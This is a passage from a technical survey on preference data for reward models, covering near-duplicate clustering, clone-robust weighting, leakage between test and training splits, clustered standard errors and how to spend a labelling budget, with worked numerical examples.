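Similar texts can also reveal a prolific author when a dataset has no contributor identifiers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents a cleaned version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. It reports that 119 of the original questions, or 2.7%, were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The paper suggests that many such near-copies came from the same person, probably because of how the work was rewarded. SimpleQA is a test set, not preference data, but people paid to write preference prompts can have the same incentive to reuse a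 template.

### From similar texts to clusters

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used a simple form of clustering that removed duplicate prompts by checking for long stretches of identical opening text. This catches repeated prompts from a customer who sends the same instructions hundreds of times with a different product name at the end. It misses near-duplicates whose first few words differ, and it can wrongly match two different questions that follow the same long document.

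Newer methods compare embeddings. In a typical example, *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, put the prompts in lower case, stripped out spaces and punctuation, and removed exact copies. It then computed an embedding for each prompt, clustered prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, and kept one prompt from each cluster. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.)

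RMGAP's clustering is greedy, which usually means going through the prompts in order and dropping any that closely resemble one already kept. The result depends on the order. If prompt B resembles both A and C, but A and C do not resemble each other, starting with A keeps A and C, while starting with B keeps only B. Merging every chain of similar prompts removes this dependence, but a long chain can connect prompts with little in common.

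Keeping one prompt per cluster suits a benchmark, which needs variety, but it wastes preference data. Two people who ask the same question and judge newly generated responses provide two separate judgements. Capping or weighting each cluster keeps more of this information, and the earlier formulas for both apply with clusters in place of prompts.

Responses need clustering too, because a language model's responses to a prompt often concentrate around a few answers and styles, each worded in many ways (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). Suppose a prompt has ten responses, seven of them near-copies of each other and three distinct, and judges compare all 45 pairs. A developer could weight each response by one divided by the size of its cluster, and each pair by the product of its two responses' weights.

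| Type of pair | Number | Share of loss, equal weights | Share of loss, cluster weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies | 21 | 47% | 7% |
| A near-copy and a distinct response | 21 | 47% | 47% |
| Two distinct responses | 3 | 7% | 47% |

The shares assume that every pair has the same loss, as at the start of training. When pairs are weighted equally, nearly half of the loss comes from choices between near-duplicate responses, which provide little information about what people want.

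Developers can also cluster responses by the model that wrote them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of Arena votes, sorts pairs of models by whether they are versions of one model, sizes within one family, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. This method does not require the text of the responses. However, related models do not always give similar answers, and the sorting involved judgement calls about 13 models.

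### Approximate clones and average win rates

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives the most complete theory of near-duplicate responses. It adapts a principle from the study of elections that adding a near-copy of one candidate should not change the outcome of a good voting rule. Here the candidates are responses, the voters are judges, and the outcome is the full set of reward scores.

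Let $M$ be a finite set of responses to one prompt, each represented by an embedding, and let $r_M$ be the scores that a training method learns from comparisons among them. Add a response $x'$ to get a larger set $M'$. The method is robust to approximate clones if, for every $M$ and every $\delta > 0$, there is an $\epsilon > 0$ such that whenever $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of some $x$ in $M$,

$$|r_{M'}(x) - r_{M'}(x')| \leq \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |r_{M'}(z) - r_M(z)| \leq \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in M$$

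Under this definition, the two near-copies get nearly the same score, and no existing score changes much. The definition assumes representative data, meaning that for each pair of responses, the share of judgements each one wins matches the population's preferences.

Standard training does not meet this condition. Regularised maximum likelihood minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty on large scores, whose strength is $\lambda$:

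$$-\sum_{x, y \in M} p(x \succ y)\, \log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{x \in M} r(x)^2$$

Here $p(x \succ y)$ is the share of judgements that prefer $x$ to $y$. At the minimum the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so for each of the $m$ responses

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{y \in M} p(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{y \in M} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\, r(x)$$

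The left side is the response's average win rate in the data. The right side increases with $r(x)$, so the method ranks responses by average win rate, much like the Borda count voting rule. This average depends on which opponents the response faces, so duplicating one opponent changes it.

Procaccia and colleagues' counterexample has three responses and three types of judge, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. In the table, a response counts as beating itself, or an exact copy of itself, half the time.

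| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Average after copying C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| B | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| C | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

A has the highest score at first. B usually beats C, while A narrowly loses to C, so copying C puts B on top even though no judge's opinion has changed.

The reversal can happen only when no single set of scores can reproduce the preferences. In the table, the preferences form a cycle, since most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If one set of scores matched every win rate, it would fit each pair as well as possible, and clones would change the result only slightly, through the penalty. With plenty of data and a flexible model, clones therefore matter mainly when judges have conflicting tastes.

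### Weighting by share of response space

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each response a weight $w(x)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to $x$ than to any other response in the data. The new objective is

$$-\sum_{x, y \in M} w(x)\, w(y)\, p(x \succ y)\, \log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{x \in M} w(x)\, r(x)^2$$

The method now ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, in which an opponent from a crowded region counts for less.

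In their illustration, the response space is a unit square. They place responses at three of its corners, then add a near-copy of the response at (1, 1).

| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | none | 0.395 |

The two copies together have a weight of 0.420, compared with 0.375 for the corner alone. With equal weights, their combined share would have risen from a third to a half.

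The main theorem is that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each judge's preferences change gradually with a response's position in the space. The proof bounds the change in scores by a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where the constant depends on the responses already present.

### The "Describe Paris" experiment

The researchers also tried the method on neural networks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then played three types of judge:

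| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | Really likes | Mildly interested | Very uninterested |
| Art | Mildly interested | Very uninterested | Really likes |
| Food | Very uninterested | Really likes | Mildly interested |

One dataset had 1,000 pairs about romance, art and food. A second dataset of the same size added "restaurants" as a near-copy of food. Standard training gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted method, the averages for all three topics stayed roughly the same. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

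This controlled comparison shows that the effect can survive in a neural network when each response appears in only one pair. But the researchers chose judges with the same pattern of preferences as the counterexample, with romance as A, art as B and food as C, so copying food should put art on top. They tested only one prompt, and an AI model did all the judging. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show how common clones are, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not divide neatly by topic.

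The experiment also differs from the theory, which assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, whereas preference datasets often have one. The researchers suggest clustering responses first and treating each cluster as a single response, so that each has many comparisons. The method would then depend on the same clustering choices as simpler approaches.

The weights are also hard to interpret. The researchers estimated them by scattering 100,000 random points over a unit cube in the embedding space, which had about 1,500 dimensions, and finding the nearest response to each point. In so many dimensions, a typical point is more than ten units from every response, while no two responses are more than two units apart. A response's weight may therefore depend more on how far it extends in random directions than on how crowded its neighbourhood is. When the researchers repeated the test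 with a space closer to the observed responses, romance came first on both datasets.

### Uneven weights for near-copies

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) criticise the nearest-region weights because near-copies can get very different weights. In the square, the near-copy has 16 times the weight of the original corner. If the near-copy moved along the edge to within 0.001 of the corner, the corner's weight would fall to 0.00025. If it landed exactly on the corner, the two would split the region and get 0.1875 each.

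Weighting near-copies in a cluster unevenly does little harm in theory, because they have nearly the same win rates and only their total weight matters. But when each response has only one judgement, uneven weighting can put almost all of the cluster's weight on one person's choice.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed an alternative weighting method for combining benchmark scores. It draws a ball around each item, divides every point in a ball equally among the items whose balls contain it, and rescales the totals to add up to 1. The full method averages over a range of radii, but with a single radius of 0.3, the near-copies in the square would get 0.19 each and the other two responses 0.31 each. The radius has to suit the data. If it were below 0.05, the balls around the copies would not overlap, and the copies would count as two separate responses.

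There is a proof that no rule that treats symmetric items alike can always keep a cluster's total weight steady and give its members nearly equal weights, so a developer has to choose which property matters more. Suppose that one response stands alone and three others are near-copies of each other, two of them especially close. Keeping totals steady at each level of clustering gives the lone response a weight of 1/2, the two closest near-copies 1/8 each and the third 1/4, even though all three near-copies are almost identical.

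### When similar texts differ in substance

All these methods assume that people judge texts with similar embeddings in much the same way. This assumption can fail badly for responses. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ by a single digit that makes one of them wrong, and the choice between them is excellent training data on accuracy. Clustering could remove that pair or give it very little weight.

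Differences in numbers matter less when identifying duplicate prompts than duplicate responses. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that prompts its question-writing model to treat two questions as duplicates if they need the same reasoning, even when the wording and numbers differ. This definition is sensible for exam questions, but applying it to responses would merge right answers with wrong ones.

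*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) avoids the problem by defining approximate clones by how voters rank them instead of by their features. A right answer and a wrong one are then not clones if most judges rank other responses between them. But this definition requires many judgements of the same responses, which most preference datasets lack.

Similarity scores are imperfect evidence that two texts mean the same thing. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares cosine similarity with actual duplication for competitive programming problems and texts from training data. Fewer than 1% of matches with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, but above 0.8 the share was still only 60% to 85%. A developer who dropped every match above 0.8 in that data would discard many texts that were not duplicates.

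No single similarity cutoff works for every embedding model, because each model spreads texts differently. *RMGAP* used 0.70, *SimpleQA Verified* 0.77 and the exam-question pipeline 0.90, all with different embedding models. *SimpleQA Verified* also compared exact words and reviewed by hand every match above a second cutoff. For preference data, a developer could read a sample of matches at several cutoffs and choose one at which most are true duplicates. Giving clustered pairs less weight is safer than dropping them, because a wrongly clustered pair still has some influence.

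### Whether popularity should count

As with caps, frequent requests should get more weight if future users will make them just as often. Many Arena prompts recur from month to month, which suggests lasting demand, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that models can easily learn these patterns and overfit to the platform.

The argument for keeping near-duplicates is weaker for responses than for prompts. People choose what to ask, but the number of near-identical answers depends largely on how a developer sampled and filtered a model's output, as Halpern and colleagues point out. The exception is when the responses come from the model that the developer is about to train. The average win rate against them then measures how often a response beats what that model would otherwise produce, which is a reasonable target, and removing near-duplicates would change it.

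Even for prompts, the number of pairs is a poor measure of popularity. For example, 119 questions about Colombian municipalities from one paid writer don't show the demand that 400 cover-letter requests from 400 people would. Repetition can also be deliberate, and Procaccia and colleagues list adversarial manipulation among the causes of unbalanced data. A developer with contributor identifiers could weight each cluster by the number of different people who asked. Without identifiers, a compromise is to weight each cluster by the square root of its size, so that the 400 requests would count as much as 20 unrelated ones. Both suggestions rest on reasoning, not on training experiments.

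### Evidence from training runs

The published comparisons do not isolate the effect of removing near-duplicates on a reward model. The closest, *R3* (2025), trained reward models on about 14,000 examples and found that picking examples at random gave consistently worse results than picking them for diversity. This was a controlled comparison, but selecting for diversity can change the mix of topics as well as the number of near-duplicates.

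In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined five preference datasets into a mixture called UltraMix, removing redundant and low-quality examples. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best of the five, yet language models trained on it with DPO did better on key benchmarks. The researchers also selected for prompt quality, useful task types and labels that a separate reward model agreed with. In four of the five datasets, that reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels, so cleaner labels alone could explain the gain.

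A direct test would be to remove near-duplicates from one copy of a dataset and the same number of random pairs from another, keeping the mix of topics the same in both. Repeating this at several similarity cutoffs would show when clustering starts to discard useful differences. The test prompts would also have to exclude near-duplicates of the training prompts, because these would favour a model that had memorised its training data.

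## Test splits, accuracy and error bars

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. When a few prompts or contributors account for many of the pairs in a dataset, test pairs can share them with training pairs, which inflates the measured accuracy, or with each other, which makes the measurement look more precise than it is.

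### What a random split leaks

The simplest split assigns each pair at random to the training or the test data. If a random 10% of the pairs in the earlier 10,000-pair example go into the test set, about 98% of the test pairs have a prompt that also appears in the training data.

When training and test pairs share responses, some test labels can be inferred from the training labels. Suppose a thread has 50 ranked replies. If the training data contain A over C and C over B, then A must beat B, so a model that has memorised the first two labels can get the third right. If a random 10% of the thread's pairs are in the test set and the rest are in the training set, about 95% of the test labels follow from two training labels. Most of the exceptions are pairs of replies ranked next to each other. A model could therefore do very well on this thread without learning anything that helps with other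 threads.

A random split of HH also puts practically all of the judges in both the training and test sets, because each judge made so many comparisons. A model that has learned a prolific judge's taste therefore scores higher on the test.

Other splits keep some of these things apart:

| Unit held out | New in the test data | Possible overlap with training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Only the particular comparison | Prompts, responses, prompt authors, judges |
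| Response | Responses | Prompts, prompt authors, judges |
| Prompt, thread or conversation | Prompts and their responses | Reworded prompts, prompt authors, judges |
| Prompt author | Authors and most of their prompts | Requests that several authors make, judges |
| Judge | Judges | Prompts, responses, prompt authors |

Holding out both prompts and judges removes a lot of data from training and leaves only a small set for testing the two together. If judges work on random prompts and the developer holds out 10% of each, only 1% of judgements have both a new prompt and a new judge, while 81% have neither. The remaining 18% have one or the other, so they can't go into training, but they are useful for testing new prompts and new judges separately.

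The right split depends on how developers will use the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that during RLHF, a reward model scores only the prompts in that stage's training set, with responses from the language model in training. If the preference data came from the same prompts, it's useful to measure accuracy on new responses to them. If other people will run the reward model on their own prompts, it's better to hold out threads or authors.

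### Three published splits

Stanford split SHP by post, putting 90% of each subreddit's posts in training, 5% in validation and 5% in test, so no thread appears in more than one split. Because some posts have many more pairs than others, the test set's share of the pairs varies from 3.2% on askbaking to 7.0% on askphysics. Reworded versions of a question can still appear in both training and test data, since the researchers found many of the posts by searching for ones similar to each subreddit's top posts. If a test post has just two close matches in the dataset, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is in the training data. The same people can also write replies or vote in both the training and test data.

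Ouyang and colleagues split the InstructGPT data by user ID, so if a customer reuses a template, all the resulting prompts stay on the same side of the split. A split by prompt would not guarantee this. But two customers can make the same request in different words, and OpenAI's check for identical opening text would miss that. The split also didn't separate the roughly 40 contractors who ranked the responses. OpenAI measured accuracy on unseen contractors in the separate experiment described earlier.

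For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, took one pair from each prompt, and used half the pairs for validation and half for testing. They then removed every example with one of these prompts from the training data, but kept the same users' other prompts. The app lets people edit their prompts, so the training data can include a test prompt with one word changed, judged by the same person. Users averaged nearly nine prompts each, so such overlap is probably common. The model's accuracy of 70.5% therefore partly reflects how well it predicts the choices of people whose other choices were in its training data.

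In Pick-a-Pic's test set, though, no two of the 500 pairs share a prompt or a user, so the pairs are close to independent and the ordinary standard error applies, which is at most 2.0 percentage points. The paper's own figure of ±0.142 reflects differences between three training runs and leaves out the chance variation in which pairs were in the test. The model beat human experts by 2.5 points, and if its scores and theirs had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of that lead would be up to 2.1 points. So 500 pairs are probably too few to establish that the model is better than the experts.

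### Averages over pairs and over prompts

"Accuracy" has two meanings in this literature. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) averages over all pairs, counting equal scores as half right. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines accuracy for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If $A_p$ is the accuracy on the $n_p$ pairs of prompt $p$, and the test set has $n$ pairs and $S$ prompts, the two versions are

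$$\text{accuracy over pairs} = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{n} A_p, \qquad \text{accuracy over prompts} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_p A_p$$

Accuracy averaged over pairs and accuracy averaged over prompts are equal when every prompt has the same number of pairs. Otherwise, they can rank two reward models differently. Suppose a test set has one prompt with ten replies, and therefore 45 pairs, plus 55 prompts with one pair each. The first prompt gets 45% of the weight in the average over pairs but less than 2% in the average over prompts.

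| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Large thread, 45 pairs | 40 right (89%) | 25 right (56%) |
| 55 small threads, one pair each | 33 right (60%) | 44 right (80%) |
| Accuracy over pairs | 73% | 69% |
| Accuracy over prompts | 61% | 80% |

Model X has the higher accuracy averaged over pairs only because it does well on one large thread. Model Y is the better choice for a developer who cares about new prompts, unless those prompts will mostly resemble that thread. Reporting both the per-pair and per-thread averages takes almost no extra work and shows whether a few threads determine the result.

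### Clustered standard errors

The ordinary standard error assumes that test pairs are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered version for language model evaluations whose questions come in related groups. It works for a reward model's accuracy over pairs too, with prompts as clusters:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2} \sum_{c} \, \sum_{i<j \,\in\, c} e_i\, e_j}$$

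Here $e_i$ is the result on pair $i$ (1 if the model orders it correctly, 0 if not) minus $\bar{s}$, the accuracy over all $n$ pairs. The first term, $SE^2$, is the square of the ordinary standard error, approximately $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n$. The double sum adds the products $e_i e_j$ for every two different pairs in the same cluster $c$. The 2 appears because each product occurs twice when a cluster's total deviation is squared. A product is positive when the model gets both pairs right or both wrong, and negative otherwise. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

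For Model X, the ordinary standard error is 4.5 points and the clustered one is 8.1. Miller found similar gaps in real evaluations of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10, so the size of the correction is hard to guess.

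To compare two reward models, Miller applies the same idea to the difference between their results on each pair:

$$SE_{X-Y} = \frac{1}{n} \sqrt{\sum_c \Big( \sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar{d}) \Big)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if only X is right on pair $i$, −1 if only Y is right and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference. Hard prompts largely cancel out in such a comparison, as they do with losses, but this doesn't help when the models differ mainly on one large thread. Suppose X is right on every pair in the large thread that Y gets right, and Y is right on every small thread that X gets right. X's lead of 4 points over pairs then has a standard error of 5.1 points if the clusters are ignored, and 13.6 points with the formula above. Y's lead of 19 points over prompts has a standard error of only 5.4. The data favour Y on new prompts, while X's apparent lead over pairs means very little.

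Both formulas assume that clusters are independent. If the same judges labelled pairs on many prompts, clustering by prompt alone does not account for the judges' influence, and the two-way methods described earlier are a better choice.

### When a few clusters dominate

In this example, the large thread accounts for 94% of the sum under the square root in the formula for the standard error of X's lead. The standard error of 13.6 points therefore depends almost entirely on one thread, and a different large thread could have given a very different figure.

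Hansen and Lee (2019), in *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples*, derive conditions under which clustered averages become reliable as a dataset grows. The first is that the largest cluster's share of the observations, $n_g/n$, shrinks to zero. Otherwise, one cluster can keep the average away from the true value however much data is added. They show that this condition is equivalent to $\sum_g n_g^2/n^2$ shrinking to zero, so the effective number of prompts, as defined earlier, has to grow without limit.

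The usual confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, also needs the average to follow a normal distribution. For this, Hansen and Lee set a much stricter condition, that $n_g^2/n$ shrink to zero for the largest cluster, and also limit cluster sizes overall. In the 10,000-pair example, the largest prompt has only 6.4% of the pairs, but $n_g^2/n$ is $640^2/10{,}000$, or about 41. These conditions describe a growing dataset, so no single dataset can strictly satisfy or break them, but a value as large as 41 is a clear reason to doubt the interval.

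One of their examples shows how much a few large clusters can reduce precision. Half of the observations are independent, and the other half are in large clusters of identical observations. With 10,000 observations and clusters of 100, there are 5,000 single observations and 50 large clusters. That makes 5,050 clusters, counting each single observation as its own cluster, but the average is only as precise as an average of about 198 independent observations.

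If cluster sizes have a Pareto tail with an exponent below 2 and observations within a cluster are positively correlated, the cluster totals have infinite variance and the standard theory of cluster-robust inference does not apply (Sasaki and Wang, 2022, *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*). Most of the Reddit estimates given earlier for the tail exponent of pairs per thread are below 2. SHP's limit of 50 comments per post keeps the variance finite, so the theory would apply with enough posts. But each subreddit has at most 375 test posts (5% of 7,500), and a few posts near the comment limit could dominate its result.

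Simulations with 50 clusters show the problem. They estimated the effect of a treatment given to whole clusters and counted how often a test at the 5% level rejected the true value.

| Tail exponent of cluster sizes | Usual clustered method | Weighting by one over cluster size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 27.2% | 7.3% |

With only fifty clusters, neither method reaches 5%, but only the usual method gets much worse as the tail gets heavier. For a simple average such as accuracy, weighting each pair by one over its cluster's size gives the average over prompts. Accuracy over prompts therefore also has a statistical advantage, because no thread can dominate its standard error.

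*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023), which replaces this paper, proves that the usual test statistic is asymptotically normal only if the cluster totals have a stability index of 2, which roughly means a tail exponent of 2 or more. Standard bootstraps that resample whole clusters also fail when the index is below 2. In practice, a statistical test rejected the normal case for 24 of 31 articles that used clustered standard errors in two leading economics journals.

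A developer who wants the average over pairs can use the paper's subsampling method. It repeatedly draws a small subset of the clusters, calculates the test statistic on each subset, and uses the spread of the results to set a critical value in place of the usual 1.96. The method works for tail exponents above 1, whereas the weighted average also works at 1. Chiang and colleagues warn against capping large clusters at a fixed number of random observations. If a reward model is more accurate on long threads, a capped test set gives a biased estimate of its accuracy over all pairs.

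### Error bars in current benchmarks

Clustered standard errors are still rare in reports on reward models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for calculating them, observes that the literature has mostly reported evaluation results without error bars. Most recent reward-model benchmarks also omit error bars, though not all of them need clustering.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model picks the one correct response out of four, so each prompt gives a single result and there are no clusters of pairs to correct for. The final score is an unweighted average over six domains, so a prompt in the smallest domain (102 prompts) counts nearly five times as much as one in the largest (495). The main results table gives no error bars. The domain sizes and scores imply a standard error of roughly 1.1 points for the top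 model's 84.1%, and three of the models just below it are within half a point of each other.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports ordinary binomial intervals of about three points either way. This is reasonable because each of the 2,830 pairs comes from a different user.

*RMGAP* needs clustering more, but its main accuracy tables have no error bars. It has 1,097 groups, each with four responses and 12 prompts. Each prompt suits one of the responses, which the reward model has to score above the other three, so each group gives 36 comparisons and the benchmark about 39,500. If all the comparisons were independent, the best model's 70.0% accuracy would have a standard error of 0.2 points. If all 36 results in each group were identical, the standard error would be 1.4 points. The second and third models in the main table are 0.7 points apart, so the correlation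 within groups matters for the ranking.

Clustering could also lower the standard error here, which is another reason to calculate the correction. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would rank each group's four responses in the same order every time. It would get exactly 18 of the 36 comparisons right in every group, so the clustered standard error would be zero.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) presents a larger benchmark with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses, an average of about six per prompt, so many comparisons share a prompt. The paper acknowledges that developers may end up training on its test data and suggests adding new public votes as a partial remedy.

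### Two votes out of 57,477

A result can also depend heavily on a few individual pairs. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

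Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers use an approximation. Chatbot Arena gives each language model $i$ a Bradley-Terry score $\hat{\theta}_i$, fitted to all the votes. Imagine that each vote has a weight of 1, and let $\psi_n$ be the rate at which the gap between models $i$ and $j$ changes with the weight of vote $n$. Removing a set of votes $I$ then changes the gap to approximately

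$$\hat{\theta}_i - \hat{\theta}_j - \sum_{n \in I} \psi_n$$

The method removes the votes with the largest $\psi_n$, which do the most to keep the leader ahead. It then refits all the scores without them and checks whether the order has changed. The reversals it reports are therefore exact, but it can miss some because it uses an approximation to choose which votes to remove.

Both votes recorded losses by the second-placed model, GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a lot of influence because, if a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects its score 19 times as much as a win. The lead was also tiny, since two votes decided it even though GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more comparisons than any other model. MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355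 human votes to change the leader.

This kind of fragility is related to concentration, since in both cases a small part of the data determines the result, but either can occur without the other. Two votes can decide a close contest even in a dataset with one pair per prompt and one per judge, which has no concentration. A thread with 640 pairs can largely determine a reward model's accuracy even though removing any two of its pairs would change almost nothing.

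To adapt the method to concentration, one could sum $\psi_n$ over all the votes from one source (a prompt or a person), then remove those votes and refit. For a reward model's test accuracy, it's enough to leave out each source in turn and recalculate. In the earlier example, leaving out the large thread turns X's 4-point lead, measured over pairs, into a 20-point deficit.

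## Spending a labelling budget on more prompts or more pairs per prompt

Caps and weights apply to pairs that already exist. A developer still planning a dataset can avoid some concentration by choosing how to spread the labels across prompts. With a budget for 10,000 labels, they could collect one pair on each of 10,000 prompts, or ten pairs on each of 1,000.

Suppose the dataset has $P$ prompts with $k$ pairs each, and consider the average of some quantity over all the pairs, such as a reward model's loss. Let $s_b^2$ be the variance between prompts and $s_w^2$ the variance between pairs on the same prompt. Then

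$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{s_b^2}{P} + \frac{s_w^2}{Pk}$$

If the number of labels $Pk$ is fixed, the second part is the same for every plan, while the first shrinks as the developer adds prompts. One pair per prompt therefore gives the most precise estimate whenever prompts differ at all.

Several pairs per prompt make sense when suitable prompts run out or cost money. Suppose a new prompt costs $h$ times as much as a labelled pair, including any new responses the pair needs. The within-prompt correlation $r$ equals $s_b^2/(s_b^2 + s_w^2)$. Minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

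$$k = \sqrt{h\,\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

pairs per prompt, rounded to a nearby whole number. The table shows what a budget of 10,000 buys at $r = 0.1$ if each labelled pair costs 1.

| Pairs per prompt | Effective sample size, free prompts | Effective sample size, prompts cost 4 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 9,091 | 3,030 |
| 6 | 6,667 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 3,448 | 2,874 |

At $r = 0.1$, a second pair is worthwhile once a prompt costs more than about 22% as much as a labelled pair. Labelling prices vary enough to change the best number of pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that its human-labelled pairs cost between $0.10 and $0.70 each. If a prompt costs $0.40 to write, six pairs per prompt is best at the lower price and two at the higher one. Prompts that users have already typed into a product cost almost nothing, so one pair each is best.

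These figures again describe the precision of an average. They are also based on the assumption that all pairs on a prompt are equally correlated, so they overstate the precision of plans that draw many pairs from one ranking.

### Extra responses as better examples

The best-known experiment on this choice favours more responses per prompt over more prompts. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) held the total number of responses fixed and varied the number of prompts. They started from HH, which has two responses per prompt, and added two more per prompt from other language models. A reward model, rather than people, then ranked all the responses.

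They trained language models in two ways. One method learns from the whole ranking, and the other only imitates the top response. A second reward model scored the results. These are the scores for the larger of their two base models, LLaMA-7B, with 48,000 responses in total:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Possible pairs | Score, whole ranking | Score, top response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
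| 24,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 55.16 | 54.63 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 48,000 | 55.89 | 55.53 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 72,000 | 57.50 | 56.13 |

Four responses per prompt on half the prompts beat two per prompt on all of them in all 12 comparisons across base models, training methods and budgets, by 1.25 to 2.43 points. The total number of responses was the same, but the number of possible pairs tripled, so the experiment does not show how to spend a fixed number of pairwise labels.

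The last column suggests that much of the gain came from better text to imitate. A model that imitates the top response never sees a rejected one, and it has half as many examples in the bottom row as in the top row. It still improved, presumably because the best of four responses is usually better than the best of two. Extra responses can therefore help a language model even if the extra comparisons add nothing.

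*Finding the Sweet Spot* supports the same conclusion, although the total number of responses it scored grew. It kept one pair per prompt but increased the number of responses sampled for each prompt from 5 to 200, and scored them with a reward model. Language models trained with DPO on the best response against the worst stopped improving or got worse as the sample grew. They did improve, up to a point, when the best response in the whole sample was paired with the worst of only five, so the larger sample was useful for choosing the preferred response but not the rejected one.

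### Extra responses for a reward model

A reward model doesn't generate text, so a better response helps it only by making new comparisons possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied this by generating $N$ candidate responses, picking the best, and pairing it with one of the others. Each set of candidates gives one pair, whatever the value of $N$.

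In their theory, increasing the number of candidates, $N$, has two opposing effects. It makes the gap between the two responses clearer, so the model needs fewer pairs to learn the right order. But the chosen response then nearly always comes from the top of the quality range, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. In simulations, a larger $N$ worked better when pairs were scarce. With 131,072 pairs, two candidates outperformed eight by up to 10%.

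On real prompts, with another reward model supplying the labels, 2,048 pairs, each chosen from 16 candidate responses, gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from two candidates each. The smaller dataset needed twice as many generated responses and may also have needed more judging. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 tournaments take 30,720, nearly four times as many as the larger dataset needed. Pukdee and colleagues say that a tournament can find the best of $N$ with about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds, which is four for 16 responses. Choosing pairs from 16 candidates saves labelling only if a judge can pick the best one at a glance, as might be possible with images.

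The same paper gives a reason not to apply results for language models to reward models. Pukdee and colleagues varied the mix of candidate responses but kept four per set. Including more high-scoring responses lowered the reward model's accuracy on all three datasets, which covered safety, mathematics and general requests. For safety, including low-scoring responses helped most, probably because the model had to learn to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones.

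None of this varies the number of pairs per prompt, and other reward-model studies are only slightly more relevant. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin kept the training set the same size and compared random pairs with pairs whose two responses were dissimilar. Dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Enlarging the training set often did not improve accuracy on a general benchmark, so more pairs of the same kind may add little. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) concludes that the variety of problems matters more than the number of labels for reward models that grade each step of a solution. However, the two datasets it compared differed in size and labellers as well as variety.

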